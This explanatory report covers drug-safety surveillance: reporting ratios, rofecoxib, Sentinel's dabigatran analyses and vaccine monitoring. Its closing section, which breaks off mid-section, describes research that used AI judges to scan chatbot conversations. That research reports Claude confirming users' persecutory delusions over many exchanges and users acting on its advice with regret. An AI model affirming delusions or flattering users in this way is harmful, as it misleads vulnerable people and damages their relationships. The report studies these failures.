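The FDA doesn't know from the reports how many people took a drug, so it cannot calculate how often a reaction happens. Analysts get around this by comparing a drug's reports with the reports for other drugs. The simplest such measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

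PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the event) ÷ (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 30 of them mention liver failure. It also holds 100,000 reports about other drugs, of which 200 mention liver failure:

PRR = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.2% = 15

If the new drug's reports had the same mix of events as reports for other drugs, about 2 of the 1,000 would mention liver failure. Thirty do, which is far more than expected, so somebody should read those reports closely.

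The ratio needs no denominator because the number of users cancels out. Suppose N people take the drug, each has a liver failure with probability f and a suspected reaction of any kind with probability g, and people report a share s of both. Then the drug's share of liver reports is:

(N × f × s) / (N × g × s) = f / g

Under-reporting also cancels out if people report liver failures as readily as other reactions, but that is a large assumption. If publicity leads doctors to report twice as many of the drug's liver failures and no more of anything else, the 30 reports become 60 out of 1,030, and the PRR rises from 15 to 29 even though no more patients were harmed.

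A PRR of 15 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver failure 15 times as likely. *Post-marketing safety signal profile of mavacamten*, an analysis of FDA reports about a heart drug, notes that measures like this show the relative frequency of reporting and cannot be used as measures of clinical risk. For example, many reports about mavacamten mention heart failure or an irregular heartbeat, which are also complications of the disease it treats.

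The ratio can also hide a real harm. Suppose the new drug also causes nausea, and patients send in 9,000 reports of it. Liver failure now appears in 30 of 10,000 reports, or 0.3%, and the PRR falls to 1.5 even though the drug injures just as many livers.

Reports about other drugs can also hide a problem, an effect analysts call masking. *Safety of BRAF+MEK Inhibitor Combinations*, a study of cancer treatments, lists masking among the limits of its method. If an older drug notorious for liver failure adds 2,000 reports of it to the comparison group, 2,200 of the group's 102,000 reports now mention liver failure, and the new drug's PRR drops from 15 to 1.4. An analyst would have to remove the older drug from the comparison to see the problem.

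Two or three reports of a very rare event can also produce an enormous ratio by chance. Analysts often use statistical methods that pull such ratios towards 1 until more reports arrive. The FDA cautions that its reports include duplicates and are unverified.

### Rare harms and common ones

Whether a doctor suspects a drug depends heavily on the background rate, which is how often the event happens to people who do not take it. Let RR be the relative risk, meaning the risk among people who take the drug divided by the risk among similar people who don't. If the background risk is b, users have a risk of RR × b, and the drug is responsible for the excess over b. So among users who have the event:

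share caused by the drug = (RR × b − b) / (RR × b) = (RR − 1) / RR

With invented numbers, here is what a million people might experience in a year on each of two drugs. One multiplies the risk of a very rare disease by 100, and the other raises the risk of a heart attack by half:

| | Very rare disease | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 1 | 10,000 |
| Relative risk | 100 | 1.5 |
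| Cases with the drug | 100 | 15,000 |
| Cases caused by the drug | 99 | 5,000 |
| Share of cases caused by the drug | 99% | 33% |

The drug that causes heart attacks injures about 50 times as many people as the drug that causes the rare disease. But doctors who blame it for a patient's heart attack will be wrong two times out of three, whereas they will almost always be right to blame the other drug when a patient taking it develops the rare disease.

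A doctor's own experience won't help much either. A doctor with 100 patients on the heart-attack drug would see an average of 1.5 heart attacks a year among them instead of 1, a difference nobody could notice. With the other drug, only about one such doctor in 100 would see a case of the rare disease in a given year. Without the drug, a group of 100 patients would be expected to have one case every 10,000 years.

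Relative risk matters more than rarity itself. McBride reported malformations in 20% of babies exposed to thalidomide, against 1.5% of babies generally. That is a relative risk of about 13, so thalidomide would have caused about 92% of the malformations among exposed babies, even though malformations are not very rare. Rarity matters because it leaves room for a high relative risk. A drug can multiply a one-in-a-million risk by 100, but a 10% risk by at most 10.

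A common harm is also harder to find in the database. If people reported heart attacks as readily for one drug as for another, and the drugs' other reports were similar, a true relative risk of 1.5 would produce a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 1.5. Analysts commonly require a PRR of at least 2 before they call something a signal, and more reporting would not raise the ratio in this example.

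Timing can help show whether a drug caused an event. FDA's guide to adverse event reporting notes that there may be good reason to suspect the drug when an event is very uncommon, unanticipated and happens soon after the patient starts taking the drug. Company reports also record whether the reaction went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when they restarted it. This is valuable evidence when the reaction is a rash, but it doesn't help show whether a painkiller caused a heart attack, because stopping the painkiller doesn't reverse the heart attack.

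The formula counts only extra cases. A drug might also harm patients by bringing forward heart attacks they would otherwise have had a few years later, so it could have played some part in more than one third of cases. Neither the patient nor the doctor could tell those cases apart from the others.

### The rofecoxib trials

Rofecoxib reached the market in 1999 as a treatment for arthritis and other pain. Its maker, Merck, hoped it would damage the stomach less than older painkillers. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older drug, for a median of nine months. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that heart attacks were five times as frequent in the rofecoxib group.

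The FDA had the results of the VIGOR trial in June 2000. Heart attack rates were 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, or about 20 heart attacks against 4 if the groups were of equal size. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, the fivefold difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The favoured explanation at first was that naproxen was protective. For that to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, an extraordinary benefit for a painkiller that was not prescribed for the heart.

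In April 2002 rofecoxib's label gained a warning about cardiovascular risk, but the drug stayed on sale. The argument ended with APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. After 18 months of treatment, patients on rofecoxib were having more heart attacks and strokes. Because this trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004.

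Even in APPROVe, most of the cardiovascular events among patients on rofecoxib would probably have happened without it. The trial found a relative risk of about 1.9, which implies that the drug caused about 47% of these events. A doctor treating one of those patients would first have had to suspect the drug, and would then have had a slightly less than even chance of being right.

Estimates of the total harm from rofecoxib depend on their assumptions. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, multiply APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients by the 80 million people who used the drug, which gives a potential 1.3 million additional events. This treats every user like a patient in a long trial. Many people took rofecoxib only when they were in pain, so the true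 number is probably well below 1.3 million, but even a small fraction of that would be a disaster.

In November 2004 the FDA scientist David Graham told a Senate committee that the country was "virtually defenseless" against another Vioxx. In February 2005 two FDA advisory committees agreed unanimously that Vioxx (rofecoxib) and two related drugs raise the risk of heart attack and stroke, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*.

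### Why the reports did not settle the matter

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, looked back through VigiBase to find when the reports would have produced a signal. They used a cautious measure related to the PRR, the low end of the plausible range for the ratio, and counted any value above 2 as a signal. By that standard, the signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal.

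The first report in their search arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. By the end of 2010 there were 2,422 reports. About 93% of those heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the publicity about the risk, a pattern known as stimulated reporting. By the time the ratio climbed above 48, nobody was taking the drug and the trials had put the relative risk nearer 2.

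Patadia and colleagues' search may understate how well the reports worked, because a broader one might have found an earlier signal. They looked for three terms: acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack), silent myocardial infarction, and signs of poor blood supply to the heart on an electrocardiogram. The list left out plain "myocardial infarction", so the search would have missed a report coded that way.

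Still, there is little reason to think that doctors reported many of these heart attacks. Heart disease is a leading cause of death in the United States, and Berman (2021) notes that asking whether a drug caused an event is less obvious when the event is common than when it is rare. Many of the patients also had rheumatic disease, which raises the risk of a heart attack. Doctors could therefore plausibly explain a heart attack without considering the painkiller.

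### What the health records contained

Health records have an advantage over voluntary reports because a hospital records a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Several teams have studied old records to work out when the problem would have shown up in them.

Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, used the simplest data, which were counts of heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006. They did not check which patients had taken rofecoxib. Their method adds up each month's differences from a baseline, so that a small but lasting rise eventually triggers an alarm. The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, when admissions were 9.3% higher than expected.

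That early alarm, in January 2000, is weak evidence. The researchers had set the method to produce one false alarm every 50 months on average, and January 2000 was the thirteenth month after the baseline period, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance of a false alarm by then. The rise that began in November 2000 is much stronger evidence, because it kept the count above the alarm level for 48 months and ended one month after the withdrawal. Admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and a type of aneurysm did not follow the same course, so a general change in the hospitals' patients is a less likely explanation.

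The rise was probably too large for rofecoxib alone to explain, though. Admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale. At APPROVe's relative risk, it could cause an increase that large only if about a fifth of the people at risk of a heart attack were taking it at any one time (0.185 / 0.9 = 0.21). Americans filled about 25 million rofecoxib prescriptions in 2001. If each lasted a month, about 2 million of the country's roughly 285 million people were taking it at a time. Celecoxib, a similar drug, may account for part of the gap, but other causes probably contributed too.

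Patadia and colleagues could link heart attacks to individual prescriptions using seven databases that covered 30 million people in four European countries. They compared the rate of heart attacks during rofecoxib use with the rate at other times. By the third quarter of 2000, the ratio was 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 6.7), four years before the signal appeared in VigiBase.

These databases also supplied the denominator that voluntary reports lack. In 2000 they contained 49 heart attacks during about 5,600 person-years of rofecoxib use, or roughly 9 per 1,000 person-years. But the method did not correct for confounding, the other differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't. If doctors gave the new painkiller to patients who were already more likely to have a heart attack, the ratio would be high even if the drug were harmless. The ratio later settled at around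 2, much closer to APPROVe's result.

### The 2026 British reconstruction

Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British general-practice records from 1999 to 2004 for a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. One of the two ways they dealt with confounding was to study only people who had received rofecoxib at some point. This removes one source of bias because it excludes people whom doctors would never have given the drug.

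The case-control analysis matched 3,218 people who had one of these events with 10,745 who did not, by age, sex, medical practice and date. It then compared current users, who had received rofecoxib in the past three months, with people who had stopped more than six months earlier. Current users had an 18% higher risk, with a confidence interval of 8% to 29%.

The case-crossover analysis used only the people who had an event and compared each person with their own past. The researchers checked whether the person was on rofecoxib in the three months before the event and in up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients were taking the drug in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones, which gave a relative risk of 1.83. A patient's sex, genes and lifelong habits cannot explain that difference, because they do not change between periods.

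To find how early each analysis could have given a warning, the researchers repeated both using only the first year of data, then the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover analysis produced a statistically significant result after two years, with a relative risk of 3.94. The case-control analysis took three years. Its estimate was almost the same at two years (1.48) as at three (1.46), but at two years there were too few cases to rule out chance.

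The two-year result has a weakness that Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. When a drug is becoming more popular, people are more likely to be taking it now than a year ago, whether or not it harms them. Suppose 20% of patients take a harmless drug in one period and 30% take it in a later one. A case-crossover analysis would give:

(0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.71

So growth in sales alone could make the drug appear to raise the risk by 71%. Use of a new drug usually grows fastest in its first years, when an early warning would be most valuable. This may partly explain why the estimate was 3.94 after two years but only 1.83 over the whole period.

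A Danish study suggests that early detection does not depend entirely on the bias from rising sales. Abbasi, Lund and colleagues (2025) used a case-time-control design, which measures the growth in use among people who did not have a heart attack and subtracts its effect. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that this design could have identified the link with heart attacks after a year and a half, while a conventional comparison of users and non-users would have taken three and a half years.

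### What hindsight adds

All these researchers knew which drug to examine and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have been watching many drugs for many kinds of harm. With 1,000 drugs and 100 kinds of event, there are 100,000 combinations to check. Even if every drug were harmless and the data free of bias, about 14 of those combinations would by chance show a result as strong as the British case-crossover result at two years. Investigators would have had to work through those false alarms, and many more caused by confounding, to reach rofecoxib.

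The researchers also knew enough to choose suitable methods. A case-crossover analysis works well for a sudden event and a drug that people take on and off, and the researchers already knew that heart attacks and rofecoxib fitted that description. Somebody screening for unknown harms would not know whether the problem would be sudden or build up over years. Brownstein and colleagues admit that their evidence is strong partly because heart attacks fell after the withdrawal, which nobody could have used to justify withdrawing the drug. Real monitoring would also have been slower. Patadia and colleagues estimate that getting access to the data could have added six months to a year.

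Hindsight adds less for rofecoxib, though, than it would for most drugs, because nobody needed to search 100,000 combinations once the FDA had VIGOR's results in June 2000. Researchers could have asked whether people on rofecoxib were having more heart attacks than similar people who took neither rofecoxib nor naproxen, a question VIGOR could not answer. Allowing for delays in the data, the reconstructions suggest that a reasonably solid answer could have been available in 2001 or 2002, at least two years before the withdrawal. It is less certain that Merck or the FDA would have acted on it, because rofecoxib had stayed on sale even after they saw a fivefold difference in a randomised trial, which is usually stronger evidence than an analysis of health records.

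## How does active drug surveillance work, and where does it go wrong?

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that could use routine health records to check drugs already on sale for harm. The FDA built Sentinel, starting with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel. One of the pilot's best-known cases was dabigatran (Pradaxa), a blood thinner meant to replace warfarin. Voluntary reports made dabigatran look far more dangerous than warfarin. Mini-Sentinel then made it look less likely than warfarin to cause bleeding in the stomach and bowel, although it was probably more likely to cause such bleeding.

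### How a Sentinel query works

Insurers and health systems in Sentinel keep their own patient records and control who can use them, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. There is no central store. Each data partner converts its records into a common format, described in *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024), so a single program can run on every partner's data.

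The FDA sends a study design to an operations centre, which sends a program to the partners. The Sentinel Initiative explains that the partners run it on their own records and return results without patients' names, which the centre pools for the FDA. The partners usually return totals, and send data on individual patients only if the question requires it.

Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* describes the dabigatran query. The program looked for people who started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and the end of 2011 and who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. It counted the days they spent on the drug and any gut or brain bleeding diagnosed at a hospital or emergency department during that time.

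The comparison included only people who had taken neither drug in the previous 183 days. Bleeding is most common in the first few months of treatment, and many patients who bleed on warfarin stop taking it. Those who have taken it for years tolerate it well, so comparing them with people just starting dabigatran would make dabigatran look worse than it is.

The partners found 16 gut bleeds among 10,599 new dabigatran users, who spent 1,032,103 days at risk:

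rate = 16 / 1,032,103 × 100,000 = 1.6 per 100,000 days at risk

Voluntary reports cannot supply this rate because they don't show how many people took the drug. They also lack data on similar people who took something else. Sentinel's data, like the health records in the rofecoxib studies, include bleeds that nobody blamed on the drug.

Insurance records still leave out a lot, such as aspirin bought at a supermarket or a bleed the patient never reports to a doctor. A person who changes insurer may disappear from the data. Diagnosis codes can also be wrong, and the FDA (2012) acknowledged that only a detailed review of medical records could show whether the codes in the dabigatran analysis were right.

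### Too many reports about a new drug

The FDA expected some reports of bleeding when it approved dabigatran, since every blood thinner causes some, but it did not expect so many. *The Drugs Most Reported for Risks* (Joszt, 2012) lists 3,781 reports for dabigatran in 2011, including 2,367 haemorrhages and 542 deaths. Warfarin, listed under its brand name Coumadin, had 1,106 reports and 72 deaths that year.

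Warfarin also had many more users. Mini-Sentinel found about four new warfarin users for each new dabigatran user, not counting people who had already taken warfarin for years. If the two drugs were equally harmful, those totals mean people were at least 14 times (3.4 × 4.1) as likely to report a harm from dabigatran as one from warfarin.

A gap that large is plausible. The FDA (2011) pointed out that reporting depends on publicity, time on the market, and whether a drug's label already lists the reaction. Doctors had known for more than 50 years that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had little reason to report another case but more reason to report a bleed on a new drug.

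FDA staff looked for other explanations, such as doctors prescribing dabigatran incorrectly, but found no general sign of this. Writing for the agency in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) called the puzzle "a salient example of stimulated reporting", as quoted by Husten (2013) in *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran*. Publicity had similarly increased reports about rofecoxib after its withdrawal.

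The FDA announced in November 2012 that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher on the new drug dabigatran than on warfarin. It relied largely on Mini-Sentinel data, which showed 1.6 gut bleeds per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin. Brain bleeding was also less common on dabigatran. The FDA said its finding agreed with RE-LY, the 18,000-patient trial behind dabigatran's approval, which had found similar rates of serious bleeding overall on the two drugs.

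### The result reverses

In the randomised trials, by contrast, gut bleeding was 41% more common on dabigatran than on warfarin (risk ratio 1.41), according to an NHS summary of a study that pooled them.

In 2014 the FDA finished a larger study of more than 134,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. This time it matched each dabigatran user with a warfarin user who had a similar recorded history. The FDA (2014) reported more gut bleeding on dabigatran and much less bleeding in the brain:

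| Evidence | Gut bleeding, dabigatran ÷ warfarin | Brain bleeding, dabigatran ÷ warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sentinel, unadjusted | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Medicare, matched patients | 1.28 (1.14 to 1.44) | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.46) |
| Pooled trials | 1.41 (1.28 to 1.55) | not in the summary |

The Mini-Sentinel ratios come from dividing its published rates. The first ratio is based on 16 gut bleeds on one drug and 160 on the other. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.74, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

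The voluntary reports had suggested an enormous difference between the drugs, but the real difference was modest and applied only to some kinds of bleeding. Mini-Sentinel's error was in some ways worse, because it got the direction of the difference wrong for gut bleeding even though it used proper rates and a comparison group.

The FDA had also rerun the Mini-Sentinel analysis with looser inclusion rules. Every version showed more gut bleeding on warfarin, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. This agreement was weak evidence because none of the versions adjusted for differences between the patients.

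For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, the Medicare study found about eight more major gut bleeds on dabigatran than on warfarin, but six fewer brain bleeds and five fewer deaths. The FDA still considered dabigatran's benefits greater than its risks.

### How a riskier drug can look safer

The usual explanation for a reversal like this is confounding, here by differences between the patients who get each drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug raises everyone's risk of bleeding by 40%, but doctors mostly keep their frailest patients on the old one:

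| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Bleeds among them | 120 (2.0%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| Other patients | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Bleeds among them | 8 (0.2%) | 25 (0.28%) |
| All bleeds per 10,000 patients | 128 | 53 |

The new drug is worse for both kinds of patient, yet patients taking it had 59% fewer bleeds in total. Anyone who saw only the last row would recommend it to people worried about bleeding.

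The imbalance in this example is extreme, though. Frail patients have ten times the risk of the others and make up 60% of one group and 10% of the other. Reconciling Mini-Sentinel's 0.44 with the trials' 1.41 requires a distortion by a factor of 3.2, which is about as large as the one in this example.

Age explains very little of the difference in gut bleeding. Warfarin users in Mini-Sentinel were older, but dabigatran users had a lower rate of gut bleeding in every age band. Dabigatran users had 16 gut bleeds, and would have had about 33 if they had bled at the same rate as warfarin users their age. Adjusting for age this way raises the ratio of the dabigatran rate to the warfarin rate only from 0.44 to 0.48.

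The FDA suggested another way that age could explain why the Medicare study and Mini-Sentinel differed on gut bleeding. In RE-LY, dabigatran's disadvantage for gut bleeding was larger in older patients. Everyone in the Medicare study was at least 65, compared with 64% of the dabigatran users in Mini-Sentinel. But even Mini-Sentinel's patients over 75 had less gut bleeding on dabigatran, so this cannot fully explain the difference either.

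Other illnesses may have mattered more. In the Medicare data, before matching, dabigatran users were less likely to have chronic kidney disease, which raises the risk of bleeding. But general frailty should have distorted the brain-bleeding results too, and Mini-Sentinel's unadjusted ratio for brain bleeding was almost identical to Medicare's adjusted one. Mini-Sentinel recorded only eight brain bleeds on dabigatran, so the similarity could be chance. Or the distortion may have affected only gut bleeding, as it would if doctors avoided giving dabigatran to people with stomach trouble.

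Mini-Sentinel may also have missed bleeds. Among people aged 65 and over, it found about 8 gut bleeds per 1,000 person-years on dabigatran, while the Medicare study found 34, even though the Medicare study counted only major bleeds. For warfarin, Mini-Sentinel found 14 and the Medicare study found 27. Medicare's patients may have been sicker, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much wider for dabigatran. In 2014 the FDA said it was still investigating why the two analyses disagreed.

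A later Sentinel study matched 25,289 people starting dabigatran with the same number starting warfarin. Bleeding outside the brain was 11% less common on dabigatran, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and older patients and those with kidney disease had more gut bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin. Careful matching removed most of the apparent protection, although part of the change may have come from the later study covering more years and counting bleeding in other parts of the body.

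This matching usually relies on a propensity score, a patient's estimated probability of receiving one drug instead of the other, given everything in their records. Analysts pair patients with similar scores who got different drugs. This can make the two groups similar in age, kidney disease and hundreds of other recorded details, but it doesn't account for unrecorded details, such as aspirin bought at a supermarket.

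The FDA knew that the first analysis was crude. Its officials listed the lack of adjustment as a limitation in their 2013 article, according to MM+M (2013), and had better studies under way. The quick query went out to data partners in August 2012 and led to a public reassurance three months later, but the better answer took another 18 months.

### Looking every week without raising false alarms

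A regulator that wants an early warning has to keep checking the data as they arrive, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tests a harmless drug once, using the usual standard for statistical significance, the risk is 5%. If the analyst tests at ten evenly spaced points as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With fifty tests, it is about 32%.

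The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several large healthcare organisations, has dealt with this problem for years. It began in 1990 and can examine new vaccination records every week. Its analysts use sequential tests, as Dai, Gradu and colleagues do with individual reports, and set the alarm threshold in advance so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5%.

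One common version compares c, the number of events so far, with μ, the number expected if the vaccine is harmless. When c is larger than μ, the analysts calculate:

score = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

The score grows as the excess becomes harder to explain by chance. If the analysts plan to stop once they reach 20 expected events, the boundary is about 3.6. When they reach 5 expected events, 12 observed events give a score of 3.5 and raise no alarm, while 13 give 4.4 and raise one. An analyst who looked only once, at that point, would need just 10 events, three fewer than analysts who look every week.

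The Datalink's best-known signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Doctors had previously given the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection at the same visit. In February 2008 the researchers told the government's vaccine advisers that seizures with fever seemed to be about twice as common after the combined vaccine, and the advisers withdrew their preference for it.

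*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein et al., 2010) later compared 83,107 one-year-olds who had the combined injection with 376,354 who had separate ones. Seizures 7 to 10 days afterwards were 1.98 times as common in the combined-injection group, or one additional seizure with fever for every 2,300 doses.

A doctor could hardly have discovered this from individual patients, because measles vaccines already cause some fevers and seizures at that point, and toddlers also have them for other reasons. With a relative risk of 1.98, about half of the seizures after the combined injection would have happened after separate injections too. Comparing the children who got the combined injection with those who got separate ones revealed the excess. The two groups were unusually similar, since the children were the same age and were being vaccinated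 against the same four diseases.

A preset boundary controls only errors due to chance. If analysts had applied one to the first Mini-Sentinel comparison, more data would have made them more certain that dabigatran protected the gut.

### Testing for an effect that cannot exist

Negative controls can catch some of the errors that more data won't fix. The analyst picks an outcome that the drug cannot plausibly affect and runs the same comparison on it. If the drug still appears to make a difference, the two groups must differ in some other way.

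In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. But they were already 61% less likely to die before the season began, when there was almost no flu to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, which could account for much or all of the apparent benefit during the season.

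Admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia served the same purpose in the Boston study of rofecoxib.

For dabigatran, an analyst could have compared hospital admissions for pneumonia between dabigatran and warfarin users. A blood thinner should neither cause nor prevent pneumonia, but frail people get it more often. If warfarin users had three times as many admissions, the gut-bleeding result would have looked very doubtful. Equal numbers would have been only partly reassuring, because doctors might have steered people with stomach trouble away from dabigatran, which would distort the gut-bleeding figures but barely affect those for pneumonia. A negative control detects only the biases it shares with the outcome of interest, so analysts often use dozens of them.

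### What Sentinel can and cannot answer now

Sentinel is now much larger than its pilot. About 138.7 million people are currently adding new data, and more than 120 of its drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA regulatory actions or discussions, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. A study counts toward that total even if it only contributed to a discussion, and the total doesn't measure how often Sentinel found a harm early or got an answer right.

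*Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System* (Maro, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a better picture of Sentinel's limits. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA used Sentinel's main system to examine 133 safety concerns and closed 54 of them with a regulatory decision. In 197 other determinations, it judged the system insufficient for the question, most often because the concern involved pregnancy or harm to a fetus. Cancers and deaths were the next most common reasons. The system did best with blood clots, which insurance codes identify reliably.

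Those gaps are unsurprising, since insurers collect the data to pay bills. A cancer may appear years after the patient has moved to another insurer, and studying harm to a fetus means linking the mother's prescriptions to the baby's records. The FDA has been adding clinical detail to help answer some of these questions. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes a network that links insurance claims to electronic health records for about 25 million people. Health records can include test results and doctors' notes, but this network is much smaller than Sentinel's main one, which makes it less useful for studying rarely used drugs or rare harms.

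Sentinel can also scan thousands of diagnoses at once without anyone specifying a harm in advance. Testing that many requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, so a modest excess of any one diagnosis is easy to miss. Most Sentinel studies still begin with a specific concern, often one raised by voluntary reports.

### What reports find that active studies do not

A small study by staff at a Mexican drug company shows the different roles of voluntary reporting and active follow-up. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports about two kinds of eye drops with active follow-up, in which researchers telephoned patients three times and asked about reactions.

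For the glaucoma drops, the company had received 75 reports from about 195 million daily doses sold. The phone calls found 94 reactions among 246 patients. Per dose, active follow-up found more than 16,000 times as many reactions. The true gap is probably smaller, because people don't use every dose they buy, but it would still be huge. Most of the reactions found by phone were trivial, with eye irritation making up 81%.

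The voluntary reports covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 from the phone calls. Of the 75 reactions reported voluntarily, 19 were missing from the drug's label, compared with 3 of the 94 found by phone. All the reactions found by phone were mild, while the voluntary reports included some moderate and severe ones. People tend to report what surprises or frightens them, so their reports are useless for estimating how often reactions occur but quite good for finding new ones.

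The phone study was also too small to reliably detect rare reactions. With 246 patients, it had a 95% chance of seeing a reaction at least once only if the reaction affected about 1.2% of patients or more (roughly 3 ÷ 246). Voluntary reports can come from anyone who uses the product, so they can reveal a one-in-100,000 reaction if a few of the people affected report it.

Two of the reports about the glaucoma drops described hair loss. They don't show that the drops cause it, because people lose hair for many reasons and the company had no comparison group. But nobody designing a study of eye drops would have thought to ask about hair. Researchers could now compare the rate of new hair loss diagnoses among people who start these drops with the rate among similar people who start another glaucoma treatment.

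## What does reading AI conversation records find that users do not report?

AI companies can look for unreported harm in the conversations they already hold, without telephoning users. These records show every word of the product's replies but usually nothing about what the user did next, whereas the insurance records in Sentinel show both that a patient filled a prescription and that the patient later had a bleed.

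Staff cannot read millions of private conversations, so companies use AI judges, which are models that read and grade another model's conversations. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have used these judges to find harms that users seem not to have noticed, and some that users liked.

### From 1.5 million conversations to a set of summaries

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without exposing individual chats. Sharma and colleagues used it on a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. The process had four steps:

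1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" on several written scales. If it gave a rating of moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened.
3. Opus then wrote a short description of what Claude and the user had done.
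4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotes.

One summary describes conversations in which users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The summary lets researchers learn about this pattern without reading anyone's chat. However, Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that summaries did not always match the conversations, and nobody read the conversations in the main sample to check.

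### What the Anthropic study counted

Sharma and colleagues were looking for conversations that could leave people less in charge of their own lives. They defined three kinds of risk:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to believe something false.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
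- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

Reality distortion counts as severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information and the user rarely pushes back. Opus rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for it. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

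The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Signs of realised harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of them still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, often sending a message it had drafted. Opus found no realised value judgement distortion. These figures include moderate cases, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%. They are probably also too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

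None of these figures measures how often Claude makes mistakes. The scale for reality distortion explicitly excludes failed tasks, such as wrong calculations and incorrect code, so a spreadsheet built on last year's prices would not count. The first step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the figures miss some of the harm to third parties.

### How well the researchers checked the judge

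One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales to check the ratings given by the judge, Opus. Opus matched 74% of the 350 human ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%. That is good enough for a broad picture, which is all the researchers say they offer, but it is a weak basis for counting severe cases because one level can separate moderate from severe.

The 50 conversations also came from user feedback, and severe cases were deliberately over-represented. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the judge raises false alarms in ordinary use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

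Sharma and colleagues tested the first step separately, on 5,000 conversations. Haiku discarded 11.7% of those Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential. If Haiku discarded the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion in the main sample, the true rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. But the test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it could not detect conversations that both models misjudged.

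The search for realised harm was tested least. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the judge agreed with them on a handful of known examples. They had no examples of realised value judgement distortion, so its absence from the results is very weak evidence that it didn't occur.

### Users liked some of the harm and regretted the rest

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

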